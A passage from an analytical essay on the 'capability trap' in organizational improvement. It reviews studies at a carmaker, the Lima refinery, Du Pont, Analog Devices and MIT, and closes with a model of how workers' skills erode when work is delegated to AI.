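| 3 months | 12 months | from month 13 | +20 |
| 3 months | 8 months | never | −20 |

A longer delay prolongs the dip but does not change the final gain. Whether there is any gain depends on how long the fixes last, because at this rate a fix has to last more than ten months to save more time than it took. If each hour saved twice as much, the threshold would be five months, and with a three-month delay the dip would end in month 8. The first and last programs in the table have identical figures until month 11, although one eventually frees 260 hours a month and the other permanently loses 20. A manager could tell them apart early only by checking whether the fixes were wearing out.

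Faghihi, Kim and Ford (2022), in *Designing sustainability programs to avoid and escape the capability trap*, looked for helpful features of this kind. Most earlier studies had explained how existing organizations fell into the trap or got out. Faghihi and colleagues instead simulated a sustainability program that had avoided the trap and asked how to design others that would avoid it too. The features that mattered included how much energy the improvements saved, what they cost over their lifetime and how long they lasted. Engineers can estimate these quantities fairly well before installing a heating system. For training, the corresponding quantity is how long people keep a skill they seldom use, which is much harder to predict.

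### What is left of the 2001 account

The main change to Repenning and Sterman's account is that low investment no longer implies bad management. A firm that spends little on improvement may be in a trap, or it may be doing the best it can with money that depends on this quarter's sales. To tell which, an observer needs to know where the budget comes from. The maintenance department of a large chemical company doesn't lose its mechanics as soon as its plant has a poor month, so the original argument applies to it almost unchanged. The argument applies least to a start-up like the one whose founder argued with Rahmandad.

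All of these models keep the delay between neglect and its consequences, the early gain from cutting investment, and the early loss from raising it. Rahmandad says his results do not contradict the older explanation, in which misleading early results teach managers the wrong lesson. Both causes can operate in the same firm. The tipping threshold remains too, but in *Making the Numbers?* it exists only if managers react strongly enough to missed targets.

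Rahmandad or Repenning contributed to most of this work, so the models' agreement about delays adds little evidence. Where the models differ, they yield testable predictions. Low spending on improvement should be common and do little harm among firms that depend on their own sales in crowded markets. In departments with a secure budget, equally low spending should lead to falling output months or years later.

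## What interviews at an American carmaker found

In the models, people under pressure give up improvement work first, and their managers misread the result. Repenning and Sterman developed much of this account by studying two improvement programs in one division of a large American carmaker. One succeeded and the other mostly failed, although the same general manager led both.

### Two programs under one general manager

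The division designed and made electronic components and had annual sales of over $2 billion. The papers do not name the carmaker. TOCICO, a trade body for one of the methods the division used, lists Ford's Electronics Division, which made radios and engine control modules, as having adopted that method in 1991. The products and date fit, but identifying it as the same division is an inference.

Repenning did the fieldwork after both programs had ended. A team of company insiders, including a division vice-president, helped him look for programs that had been dramatic successes or failures. He then taped 64 interviews with 56 people, from executives to machine operators, asking each to describe the program, judge it and say what they would do differently. He also collected newsletters, training material and performance records, and watched people at work. The interviewees checked the written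 case histories, but could change them only where further data settled a point of fact.

The manufacturing program aimed to shorten cycle time, the time a product spends in the plant. Managers judged supervisors each day by the number of units produced per worker, so supervisors kept piles of half-finished parts between machines in case one broke down and left the next with nothing to work on. The piles took up floor space and hid faults, because a machine could make many bad parts before anyone tried to use them. Whenever materials managers cut the piles, shortages stopped the machines and the plant managers demanded the parts back.

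The general manager, who had recently come from an electronics firm, traced one product through a plant. It spent 18 days there, but people did useful work on it for only about two hours, or 0.5% of that time. His engineers were trying to shorten the time that parts spent on each machine, but doubling the speed of every machine would have gotten the product out only about an hour sooner. He focused instead on reducing the time parts spent waiting. On plant visits in May, he would point out parts that had arrived the previous August and ask why they were still there.

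Cycle time at the pilot plant fell by more than half in the first year. In the second year, a small headquarters group made every plant calculate the share of its cycle time in which work added something to the product. To do this, people had to walk the floor and question every step, and the share was often below 1%. The group then had almost all engineers and supervisors trained in the Theory of Constraints, a method for running a factory around its slowest step. Between 1988 and 1995, the division's average cycle time fell from about 15 days to less than one day. The plants freed so much floor space that the company dropped two of five planned factories, saving hundreds of millions of dollars.

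This success earned the general manager a promotion to head of the division, which also put him in charge of product development. He asked for a development process that would raise output by 50% in two years and that everyone would follow. *Getting Quality the Old-Fashioned Way* (Repenning and Sterman, 1997) reports that a task force spent almost two years designing it.

Under the new process, engineers had to settle what customers wanted before starting detailed design, and they hoped to need only one prototype. They had to document each new technology and put it on a "bookshelf" for other projects to reuse. Past a certain point, the "wall of innovation", a design could contain only proven components from the bookshelf. Senior managers reviewed every project after each of its six phases.

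The task force tried the process out on real products, one of them critical to the company's image and finances. The engineers' computers could not run the new design software, and when better ones came, other departments' software could not read the results. The bookshelf was almost empty. Repenning and Sterman report in their 2001 article that management had also started many new projects because it expected the gains. One engineer said that most of the team worked from seven in the morning until eight at night, and on weekends. To meet their launch dates, the trial teams dropped much of the new method.

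There was little data on how well the process worked, so people judged it by experience and rumor. The general manager called it half a success. The executive in charge thought it had met 80 to 90% of its aims for using new tools, but less than 20% of those for documenting customer requirements, managing projects and making the process repeatable. None of the engineers Repenning interviewed thought it had materially changed their work.

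### Why repair comes before prevention

In both programs, nearly everyone described having to choose between their "real" work and improvement. A staff member recalled that before the manufacturing program, you could tell a team leader that 20% of his output was garbage and that he should stop the line and fix the fault. He would answer that he could not meet his targets without running the line at full speed. With 20% waste, a line has to make 250 units to get 200 good ones. Engineers described a similar conflict with project management software and documentation, though few disputed that the new process was good.

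Repenning and Sterman point to four biases in judgment to explain why people neglect improvement even when they know it is worthwhile. One is that people notice what is easy to see, and a pile of defective parts is easier to see than whatever caused the defects. In a paint shop the researchers studied, scratched parts went to a repair area in full view of everyone. The scratches came from workers' watches, rings and belt buckles touching the parts during handling, and gloves and aprons solved the problem. In product development, a chief engineer said that a project with a fault three months from launch got immediate attention, while a team thirty months from launch that still did not know what its customers wanted was more likely to be told to stop complaining.

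Delay adds a second bias, in favor of extra effort. In the plants, extra effort raised output within the same shift or a few days, whereas a better development process would take years to produce benefits. The executive in charge asked Repenning to imagine the general manager telling the company's president that the division had missed its profit target because of a process that would not be fully in use for five years.

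A manager also knows roughly how many units an extra hour of production will yield, but cannot know whether an experiment will find the cause of a defect. Most people prefer the surer gain. The same executive said it was hard to spend money outside the budget, even when doing so was right in the long run, because a boss can easily tell whether a manager has kept to the budget.

The last bias is the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of spending more on something because one has already spent a lot on it. Suppose a faulty part cost $45 to make, would be worth $50 once repaired and would sell for $10 as scrap. Repairing it makes sense only if the repair costs less than $40. A manager who pays $42 to avoid wasting the $45 ends up $2 worse off than if he had scrapped the part, since the $45 is already spent. Accounts make this mistake easier because they show what the firm has spent on each faulty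 part but not what it would save by preventing the next one.

The study's evidence is weaker for sunk costs than for the other three biases. The remarks on visibility, delay and budgets come from people describing their own decisions or decisions made around them. For sunk costs, Repenning and Sterman cite only psychological experiments done elsewhere and the manager's complaint that nobody gets credit for preventing problems, which doesn't concern money already spent.

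### How pressure seems to prove that workers were slacking

When output is too low, a manager has to decide whether the process or the people are at fault. Repenning and Sterman argue that the usual clues point to the people. We tend to attribute an event to something that happened just before it, was close by and usually goes with it. A worker's effort meets all three conditions, while a bad maintenance procedure may have done its damage months ago at the other end of the plant.

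Psychologists also describe a general tendency, called the fundamental attribution error, to explain people's behavior by their character rather than their situation. Repenning and Sterman concede that researchers still argue over whether it is fundamental, or even an error. Experiments suggest that the tendency is weaker when people have time to consider other explanations, expect to be in the other person's position one day, or have to justify their judgment. Few managers in the division met any of these conditions. They were busy, did not expect to end up running a machine, and answered to their superiors for results.

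The self-confirming attribution error occurs when such a manager acts on the belief. Repenning and Sterman illustrate it with an invented example. A group needs six more productive hours per person per week to reach its target. The manager thinks people are not trying hard enough, so he raises the pressure and watches them more closely. They gain two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and the other four by skipping training, experiments and improvement work. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and attributes it all to effort, so he overestimates threefold how much his toughness increased effort.

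If the workers had no idle time to begin with, all six hours would come out of improvement, and the manager would see the same rise in output. He therefore can't tell from the rise whether they had been idle. If he had thought it equally likely that they were wasting six hours a week or none, he should still think so. He could learn more by checking what had happened to the hours for training and maintenance, but workers have good reason to hide that, since few people like telling a boss that they cannot meet all their objectives.

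When output slips months later, the manager is unlikely to connect this with the pressure he applied earlier. He concludes that people are slacking again and presses harder. But they have already given up their two idle hours, so this time all the extra working time has to come from time spent on improvement.

One project manager at the carmaker described a similar case. When his part of a product fell behind schedule, his boss made him phone in every hour until the prototype met its specifications. The team was already working around the clock, and the calls took time away from the problem. The team solved it soon afterwards, which seemed to prove the boss right.

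Managers blamed the failure of the development program on a lack of discipline. One contrasted Western engineers with the Japanese and the Germans, whose discipline he thought might be cultural or even hereditary. Engineers said they had no time to take the courses or learn the tools while also designing the product.

Repenning and Sterman side with the engineers, and some of the engineers' claims are easy to check, such as the late computers and the new duties added to old ones. But people who have failed to follow a process have as much reason to blame their circumstances as their managers have to blame them. The executive's figures do not settle which side is right either. Engineers took up tools that could help with the current product and neglected documentation that would mostly help later projects. People with no time would do that, but so would people who thought the paperwork was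 bureaucratic nonsense. A project that used the same process with a lighter workload would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study had none.

The evidence from the plants is even thinner. A supervisor said that improvement became possible once managers stopped looking for someone to "beat up" over each problem and tried to fix it. But managers told Repenning little about what they had thought of their workers before the program, so the paper's account of those views is largely an inference from the daily targets and the penalties for missing them. The general manager said he had learned at an earlier job not to blame people. His predecessor there had held one man responsible for the plant's failures, but the general manager gave the man more responsibility, and he became one of the best people there. Yet managers blamed the engineers in a program that the general manager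 had launched.

### Hidden stocks and rewarded rescues

Once people have no improvement time left to give up, managers who still think workers are holding back may invest in monitoring them through detailed work reports, video cameras or software that counts keystrokes. Repenning and Sterman cite experiments in which close surveillance caused the behavior it was meant to prevent.

Something similar happened at the carmaker before the manufacturing program. Managers wanted both less inventory and every machine busy. When the schedule called for 700 units on a line that could make 800, a supervisor would build up a hidden stock of parts so he could run the line at 800 anyway. This protected his labor figures, but the extra stock lengthened cycle times and delayed the discovery of faults. The poor results then brought closer scrutiny.

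Engineers called their weekly review meeting the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. Each hoped that someone else's delay would come to light first and give them time to catch up. Managers responded by telling teams that they had less time than they did, which led to shortcuts and more errors. The managers' distrust may have been mistaken at first, but by this stage the engineers really were hiding delays. Repenning and Sterman report that a different firm appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow the new process.

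Promotion could plausibly keep the trap going after the managers who began it have left, because people rewarded for rescues rise to senior posts, where they favor others like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that the company's culture "rewards the heroes" and that this was how they had risen. The article's evidence for this effect is interview remarks. Promotion records would show whether people who prevent problems rise more slowly.

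### One firm and two outcomes

Hindsight may have distorted what people told Repenning. The plants' records on cycle time and quality provide a check on this, but the development program had few records, so the account of why it failed depends much more on memory. The study also covers two cases chosen because they were extreme, so it can show how a program might fail but not how often programs fail in this way.

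Repenning and Sterman say they built their theory from the interviews, but they came to the carmaker with some theory already in mind. Their study was part of a larger MIT project. According to Jones, Krahmer and colleagues, in *Comparing Improvement Programs for Product Development and Manufacturing*, the project's early research looked for direct parallels with Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that had abandoned a successful quality program after its profits fell. Repenning and Sterman also checked each link in their diagram against earlier studies. Because they drew the final version to fit both programs at the carmaker, these two cases can't also test the theory, just as the two software products at Sigma can't.

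The comparison is still valuable because the same person led both programs, so differences in senior leadership can hardly explain the results. The development program failed even though it had a dedicated task force, outside advice and trial projects. Repenning and Sterman judge that it followed conventional advice on organizational change better than the manufacturing program did. They attribute the different results to delay, but the programs differed in other ways too.

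| | Manufacturing | Product development |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete one product or design | never more than a month | over three years |
| First clear results | within the first year | none that anyone could measure |
| Who worked out the early changes | staff in the plants | a central task force |
| Training and equipment | classes for almost all staff | engineers lacked time for courses, and computers came late |

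Any of the last three rows might explain much of the outcome. Delay probably contributed to some of them, since slow work yields few early results and leaves engineers under constant pressure, but it did not cause the shortage of computers. Proper equipment and a reduced workload might have determined whether a program succeeded, regardless of its speed. Two programs are too few to separate these influences.

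The study also offers less evidence about surviving a dip than its place in this literature might suggest. The paper reports no fall in output at the plants during the manufacturing program. Much of the early work there was finding out where products sat waiting, which probably took little machine time, and the general manager had to wait only a few months for results. In product development the benefits would have taken years even under ideal conditions, and the trial teams gave up much of the method long before that. Nobody knows whether the new process would have been worth the effort if they had kept to it. The division therefore offers no example of people sitting out a long dip and recovering, as some plants elsewhere did.

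## What happened at plants, a university and many firms that invested

An oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, was one of the plants that recovered from a dip in performance. How much that recovery proves depends on the comparison available, which for Lima is only the refinery's own past. Researchers have also compared organizations with computer simulations of themselves, with similar plants, and with large groups of other firms. Roughly in that order, the comparisons give better evidence of whether a program worked, but not of whether a dip came first, because the larger studies mostly record where firms ended up.

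### A refinery compared with its own past

Cost cutting in the 1980s pushed the Lima refinery into the capability trap. By the early 1990s it lagged well behind other American refineries, and its owner, British Petroleum (BP), was thinking of selling or closing it. In 1994 an equipment specialist, a maintenance training supervisor and an engineer brought in a workshop that Du Pont's maintenance team had devised.

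The Du Pont team, under a manager named Winston Ledet, had learned from its simulation model that maintenance costs would rise before they fell. Its members realized that building the model had changed their minds, but thousands of mechanics and managers could not all build one, so the team turned it into a role-playing exercise called the Manufacturing Game. *The Manufacturing Game*, a paper on the underlying model, explains the main idea, which is that the average time between failures results from managers' decisions and is not a fixed property of the equipment.

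Players run a plant that starts with frequent breakdowns. Those who play operations managers feel pressure to keep the equipment running and often refuse to release it for planned maintenance. A team that repairs only what breaks can keep its costs low for a while, but then defects build up, the equipment runs less and costs rise. If a team plans its maintenance, costs rise and running time falls at first, but both then recover. Players see these results within a few hours. A mechanic who plays the plant manager may cut preventive maintenance to save money, and then find it harder to believe that real managers do so out of stupidity.

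A game like this teaches people its designers' assumptions about the plant. It prepares the staff for a real dip in performance if those assumptions are right, but if the assumptions are wrong, it makes the staff just as patient with a program that is going to fail.

At Lima, 80% of employees eventually took part, and dozens of improvement teams formed. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months. The managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. Repenning and Sterman report the later results.

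| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures of a pump | 12 months | 58 months |
| Pump failures in a year | more than 640 (1991) | 131 (1998) |
| Hydrocarbons burned off as waste | 1.5% | 0.35% |
| Time that on-line analyzers were working | 75% | 97% |

These are large changes, but the starting figure for pump failures comes from 1991, three years before the program began, so some of the improvement may have happened in between. The results also come from the program's own staff, through their conference papers and what one of them told the researchers.

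The money figures are harder to accept. Repenning and Sterman report that the program created $43 million of new value a year at a cost of $320,000 a year, a ratio of 143 to 1, but those amounts give about 134 to 1. They also leave unclear whether the cost includes the extra maintenance spending of the first six months, which was the dip. Most of the $43 million may be the reported gain of $0.77 in cash margin per barrel, which would come to $43 million a year at about 153,000 barrels a day. Better analyzers and less burning-off explain about half of the $0.77. A refinery's margin also moves with the prices of crude oil and fuel, and these figures don't show how much that contributed.

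In January 1996, in the middle of the program, BP announced that it would sell the refinery and stepped up its cost cutting. A few months later it said it had found no buyer at a satisfactory price and would close the refinery, which employed 450 people. Some employees left. Ledet, who had retired early from Du Pont and was working with the refinery, thought this gave those who remained a clearer purpose, because they had all chosen to stay. In July 1998 Clark USA agreed to buy the refinery for $215 million and keep it running.

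The closure threat complicates Lima as evidence and also makes its results harder to explain with the theory. Cost cutting and the loss of experienced people should have pushed the refinery back toward emergency repairs, but its results kept improving. Perhaps it had already passed its tipping threshold, or perhaps people who expected to lose their jobs worked differently, with or without a maintenance program. One refinery isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

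Not every improvement at Lima started with a loss. One team stopped the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000, so it paid for itself in little more than a day. People on the team had known about the waste for eight years and could have ended it, but they had believed that they had no time for such things and could not make a difference.

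### A chip maker whose success hurt its profits

The quality program at the semiconductor maker Analog Devices worked well in its factories. Sterman, Repenning and Kofman (1997), in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs*, report that yield, the share of good chips, doubled. Products spent half as long in the plant, and defects fell by a factor of ten. But the company's financial performance got worse.

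Sterman and colleagues attribute Analog's falling profits to spare capacity, not to people taking time away from production. Suppose a factory can start 200,000 chips a month and a quarter of them work, so it has 50,000 to sell. If the yield doubles, it has 100,000. If customers want only 60,000, two-fifths of the factory's capacity is idle, but the firm still pays for the building, machines and staff. To fill the factory, the firm needs new products, which take years to develop. Analog's factories improved much faster than its product development, so it had capacity it couldn't fill, and it cut jobs. Employees could then reasonably suspect that further improvement would lead to more job cuts, which would give them less reason to look for defects.

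This dip differed from the one at Lima because the factories' capability never fell. The loss showed up in the accounts, and it came from improving one part of the company ahead of the rest. A manager who expected trouble only in the first months, while people were learning the new methods, would not have expected a later loss in the accounts.

Profits at a chip maker also depend on the market for chips, so comparing them before and after the program would not show much about its effect. Sterman and colleagues instead built a detailed simulation of the company, including its operations, accounting, product development, staff, competitors and investors, and estimated its parameters from company records and interviews. They could then change one policy while holding the rest of the company constant, which nobody can do with a real firm. But they had no real Analog that chose otherwise to check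 the results against. If they misjudged how fast demand would have grown, for example, their estimate of the harm the program did would also be wrong.

### A university's buildings and a simulated campus

Lyneis and Sterman (2015), in *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, studied the buildings of MIT, where Sterman teaches and Lyneis took his doctorate. MIT should have been able to avoid the trap because it has a large endowment, can borrow cheaply, owns the buildings it uses and has no shareholders expecting quarterly profits. Yet in 2007 an engineering firm found more than $1.4 billion of overdue repairs and replacements there. Between 2005 and 2007 the maintenance staff spent more than 85% of their hours responding to reported faults. About 40% of their hours went to urgent problems, compared with 10% or less in well-run organizations.

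Interviews with 30 people showed that the staff knew of better methods. They could explain why preventive work saves money, and they kept lists of equipment they would replace if they had the funds. One mechanic said his priorities changed perhaps every half hour, depending on "who's screaming right now."

In an earlier paper, *Green, Simple, and Profitable*, which calls the university Alpha, Lyneis and Sterman traced the pressure to relations inside the institution. Senior administrators set tight budgets, and academic departments wanted their complaints dealt with quickly. The maintenance staff coped, which encouraged the administrators to keep the budgets tight. This widens the theory, since an organization can apparently produce the pressure without competitors or investors.

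In one building, mechanics had replaced the steam traps, the devices that drain water from steam pipes, while in another they had left the old ones. Over three weeks, recorded steam use in the repaired building rose and fell with the weather, but the other building used the same amount whether it was warm or cold.

Lyneis and Sterman then used a panel regression, a statistical method that follows many units over time, to study each building's energy use per square foot from 2000 to 2006. They compared each building with itself by allowing it its own starting level, and adjusted for how hot or cold each year was. Steam, chilled water and electricity use all rose clearly over the period. They attribute most of the rise in steam and chilled water to wear, but acknowledge that electricity use also rose because laboratories and offices were adding electronic equipment. Since every building got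 older at the same rate, the method can't separate ageing from anything else that changed steadily across the campus.

When work piled up, mechanics did not work noticeably longer hours, but they closed more jobs per hour. Lyneis and Sterman estimated that doubling the pressure raised this rate by about 10%. They read this as corner-cutting, and the interviews support them, since mechanics described leaving a repair as soon as people stopped complaining. Working faster without cutting corners would have produced the same numbers.

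These data come from the years before MIT made its large investments, so they don't show a dip and a recovery. To study that pattern, Lyneis and Sterman simulated about 130 buildings up to 2030. They distinguished maintenance spending, initially about $15 million a year, from renewal spending, which pays for replacing or renovating roofs, pipes, heating and whole buildings.

| Simulated policy from 2010 | Share of maintenance work that is preventive |
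|---|---|
| No change, with $19 million a year for renewal | 3.4% in 2030 |
| $5 million a year more for maintenance, for five years | nearly 30% during the increase, then back toward the no-change level |
| $150 million a year for renewal, for five years | 13% at its peak, then back toward the no-change level |
| $150 million a year for renewal through 2030 | 42% in 2030 |
| The same, with extra maintenance money for five years, more efficient equipment, and energy savings put back into improvement until 2020 | over 70% by 2017 |

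The spending that failed in the second and third rows would have looked generous at the time. The extra $5 million a year raised the maintenance budget by about a third, and the five years of renewal cost $750 million. In an invented example of how such spending can fail, worn buildings produce 100 new faults a month and mechanics remove 70, so the backlog grows by 30 a month. With a third more staff, they remove 93, and the backlog still grows by 7. Administrators who had raised the budget by a third would see the backlog grow every month and might well conclude that maintenance money does no good.

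Without more renewal, the maintenance department could escape the trap in the simulation only with at least $15 million a year extra through 2030, which would double its budget for twenty years. In the earlier paper's simulation, a large temporary increase in maintenance staff set off a lasting shift toward preventive work, though net savings took up to six years to appear. The same researchers studied the same campus both times. They reached different conclusions about whether a temporary effort could be enough, probably in large part because the later model also allowed the buildings themselves to wear out and keep producing faults, though the increases may also have differed in size.

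The simulated dips were in cash and lasted for years. The five-year maintenance increase, added to sustained renewal, cost MIT about $4.8 million a year until 2015. After that it brought small savings that never made up for the cost, although the maintenance department was better off because breakdowns fell. With more efficient equipment as well, the energy savings exceeded the cost of that equipment after three years, and the whole package began to bring in money in 2015. Reinvesting the energy savings in further improvement made the dip deeper and longer and the final gain larger.

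Lyneis and Sterman measured the gain as net present value, the total of future savings minus costs, with later money counting for less. It was $58.5 million without reinvestment and $98.5 million with it. Both figures are relative to a campus that already spends $150 million a year on renewal, so they leave out the $3 billion that this renewal costs over twenty years. They show that the additions would pay for themselves, but not that raising renewal almost eightfold would, although the simulated backlog of repairs in 2030 was $2.9 billion smaller than with no change.

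The work MIT actually did afterwards produced at least one immediate gain. In the biology building, sensors had drifted until the system was heating and cooling the same space at once. Repairs and cleaning cost about $150,000 and saved about $360,000 a year, so they paid for themselves in five months. Lyneis and Sterman write that there was "essentially no" worse-before-better behavior. A wider program to save electricity cost $13 million and saved $4.4 million a year, so it would take about three years to recover the cost.

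An organization that has neglected its equipment for decades probably has many cheap repairs to make like the one in the biology building. That is a reason to doubt the prediction that the dip will be worst in the places under the most pressure. If the staff find the cheap repairs first, the early savings may cover part of the cost of the slower work. MIT has since borrowed $1.3 billion for its campus and raised planned spending to $200 million a year, including new construction. Lyneis and Sterman note that the test is whether performance improves over the long term.

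### Du Pont's plants compared with 23 others

Unlike Lima and MIT, Du Pont could look at plants that had not joined the program. In 1991 the company found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best chemical companies, and that its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. By the end of 1992, about 1,200 people had attended the workshop with the Manufacturing Game. Repenning and Sterman compare the plants that had put the program into practice by the end of 1993 with 23 similar plants that had not.

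| | Plants with the program | 23 comparable plants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in time between pump failures with each doubling of operating experience | 12% | 5% |
| Change in direct maintenance costs | down 20% | up 7% |

Some of the improvement in the first row would have come without the program, because plants usually get better at running their equipment as they gain experience. After three doublings of experience, pumps would last about 40% longer at the program's rate and about 16% longer at the other plants' rate.

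The second row shows why a comparison group is valuable. Costs at the program plants fell by 20%. If they would otherwise have risen by 7%, as they did elsewhere, the program left them about 25% lower than they would have been. At Lima, nobody knows how costs would have changed without the program.

But nobody assigned the plants to the two groups at random. The Du Pont team found that a plant needed several workshops before enough people were ready to change how it did maintenance. Plants that persisted may have had better managers or less hostile relations with their workers, and might have cut their costs anyway. A comparison of the two groups in the years before the program would help show whether this is so, but Repenning and Sterman do not give one.

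They also give only averages from the end of the period. Costs rose first in both the model and the game, but the article has no month-by-month figures to show whether this happened in the plants, or for how long. Costs were already lower by the end of 1993, so a typical dip must have ended within about two years. It might have been much shorter, and some plants might have had none. The maintenance case with the best comparison therefore gives less information about the dip than Lima, where the comparison was poor.

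The figures also don't show that the gains lasted. One member of the team predicted that managers would take people off the work as soon as the problems went down, and that the problems would then come back. Company-wide cost cutting then reduced staff throughout Du Pont, which, according to Repenning and Sterman, limited the company's ability to expand the program. They report no later figures on breakdowns, so the prediction remains untested.

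### Studies of many firms

Easton and Jarrell examined 108 firms that began total quality management (TQM) between 1981 and 1991, comparing each with an estimate of how it would have done without TQM. Both accounting results and share returns were better with TQM, and the advantage was greater among firms with more advanced programs. This is good evidence that committed firms gained, but a gain over several years doesn't show whether they had a bad first year or improved steadily from the start.

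Hendricks and Singhal treated a quality award as a sign that a firm's program was effective. In *Quality Awards and the Market Value of the Firm* (1996), they found that awards were good for a firm's share price. A later study, *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs* (2001), separated the years when firms were putting their programs in place from the years after. In the first period, which ended a year before the award, the winners' shares did about as well as those of comparable firms. Over the next five years, they did better by 38–46%, depending on the comparison group.

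This result shows a delay but no dip. Output or profits may still have dipped without showing up in the result, because investors who believed in a program would have held on to their shares. The study also could not include firms whose programs failed, since those firms don't win awards.

Economists often call a worse-before-better course a J-curve, after the shape of the letter. Lyneis and Sterman mention two examples, the cash flow of a successful investment and a country's trade balance after its currency loses value. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) applies the idea to new technologies. A firm that adopts one has to retrain people and reorganize work. Statisticians count the hours spent on this as a cost, but they do not count the resulting skills and procedures as something the firm has produced. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the early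 years, which can explain part of an apparent dip, and too high later, when the firm uses those skills and procedures.

McElheran, Yang, Kroff and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 to look for a J-curve among American manufacturers that had adopted artificial intelligence for production. Adopters lost productivity and profit in the short run, but those that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived went on to grow faster than other firms. The losses were concentrated in older businesses. In older plants, about a third of the loss came from dropping structured management practices, such as routines for monitoring production. This resembles the capability trap, though the cause is a new technology rather than a demand for more output.

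The depth of this dip is very uncertain. After the researchers allowed for differences such as size and age, adopters' productivity was a little over one percentage point lower than that of non-adopters. When they also tried to correct for the fact that firms don't adopt AI at random, the estimated loss was about 60 points. Part of the gap makes sense, because early adopters tend to be strong already, which hides some of the harm in the first estimate. But a firm can't predict its own loss from an estimate that depends so heavily on the method.

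The length of the dip is just as hard to determine. Two surveys four years apart cannot show the month when a plant began to recover. The later growth was also measured among early adopters that were still in business, which leaves out firms that adopted AI, lost money and closed.

### How often a dip comes first

The cases differ in what got worse, and some of the dips come from models rather than records.

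| Where | What got worse first | Depth and length |
|---|---|---|
| Lima refinery | maintenance costs | 30% higher over the first six months |
| Du Pont plants | costs and running time, in the model and game | no published figures from the plants |
| Analog Devices | profits, after factory results had improved | began after the gains in the factories |
| MIT campus, simulated | cash flow | $4.8 million a year for five years, for extra maintenance alone |
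| MIT biology building | nothing of note | five months to recover the cost |
| Quality-award winners | no loss in share price | no gain either until about a year before the award |
| AI in manufacturing | productivity and profit | one to 60 points, for an unknown time |

These cases are not enough to calculate how often improvement starts with a dip, but they suggest that lasting improvement often begins with little or no dip. The clearest examples are the butane and biology building repairs, where people corrected something that had been wrong for years and the savings came at once. A dip is more likely when a program takes people or machines away from busy production, as at Lima, or when one part of a firm has to wait for another to catch up, as at Analog. Even then, its size depends on the measure, since a campus can have fewer breakdowns in the same year that its cash flow is worst.

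How researchers come by their cases distorts the answer in both directions. Repenning and Sterman's article presents Lima and Du Pont as organizations that escaped the trap, chosen from more than a dozen case studies in which, they say, successful programs were the exception. A writer who wants to explain the worse-before-better pattern will naturally choose a refinery that went through it. The choice of failures has the same problem. *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper on how widespread the trap is, finds it behind child abuse, the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis and the troubles of American health care. A study that starts from a collapsed bridge can't show how many neglected bridges are still standing, or how many well-kept ones needed costly repairs anyway.

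Managers who give up early distort the answer the other way. Suppose 100 firms begin programs that would all bring lasting improvement, and half of the programs have a dip first. Managers abandon 40 of the 50 programs with dips and none of the others. Of the 60 programs that survive, only ten had a dip, so a study of lasting successes would find a dip in one case out of six instead of one in two. If managers react as the theory of the capability trap predicts, counting dips only at successful firms will understate how common they are.

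A manager in the middle of a bad quarter also needs to know how often a dip in output leads to lasting improvement. We can learn even less about that from these studies, because useless programs lower output too, and few people write case studies of the ones that managers stopped after three months. To find out, someone would have to list programs when they start and keep recording the same monthly figures for all of them, including those that managers drop.

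## Mathematical models of skill when work is handed to AI

Handing work to AI can bring a quick gain and a slow loss, as cutting maintenance does in a factory. Three papers from 2026 model delegation mathematically to find when the loss of skill outweighs the gain. Their notation differs, so the equations below use S for a person's unaided skill and u for the share of her work that goes to AI.

### A manager with a three-year horizon

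Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker and whoever decides how much of her work to delegate, who may be the worker herself or her manager. Output is

y = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The worker produces (1 − u)S on the tasks she keeps, and the rest of her output comes from using AI. α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β is how strongly its contribution grows with the user's skill. γ makes each additional delegated task worth less than the one before, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. α and β depend on how the AI is used, so the same language model can have different values of each. When it fills in report templates, α is high and β is low, so a senior partner gets little more out of it than a first-year associate. When a consultant uses it to think through a client's strategy, α is low and β is high.

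Skill changes according to

yearly change in S = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

The worker's skill drifts toward S̄(1 − u), where S̄ is her full potential and u is the share of her work she delegates. κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If she delegates half her work, her skill settles at half her potential.

The simplest case is β = 1, where output reduces to S + αu − γu². Delegating slightly more raises output today at the rate α − 2γu and slows the building of skill by κS̄. A unit of skill yields one unit of output a year, but it fades at the rate κ, and the decision-maker discounts future output at a yearly rate δ. To her, it is therefore worth 1/(δ + κ) in total, and she stops delegating where

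α − 2γu = κS̄/(δ + κ)

The right-hand side is the value she places on lost skill. If she did not discount the future, it would equal S̄, the whole long-run loss. Caosun and Aral set κ at 0.3 and compare a worker planning a ten-year career (δ = 0.10) with a manager who expects to stay three years (δ = 0.33). The worker counts 75% of the loss and the manager about 47%. The manager knows that skill will fade, but most of the fading will happen after she leaves.

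For an illustration, let α, γ and S̄ all equal 1, and measure output against a level of 100 without AI.

| | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Share delegated | 12.5% | 26% |
| Output at once | 111 | 119 |
| Output after 3 years | 104 | 104 |
| Output drops below 100 after | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Output in the end | 98 | 93 |
| Unaided skill in the end | 87.5 | 74 |

Output ends below 100 even when the worker decides for herself, knowing what will happen. She accepts this because she has almost seven good years first. Discounted at her own rate, her career output is about 1.6% higher than without AI. Under the manager's choice, it is about 0.3% lower at the worker's discount rate but about 7% higher at the manager's. Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases like the manager's choice, where the worker does worse over her career than if nobody had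 adopted AI. In their own example, with α = 0.8 and β = 1.3, the manager delegates 26% and the worker would have delegated 14%.

A manager can also delegate too much to AI without being impatient, because the worker's skill may have value outside the job that the manager has no reason to consider. A software engineer in a city with many employers will resist a workflow that erodes her coding skill because she could use that skill at another company, while an engineer in a company town has less reason to object.

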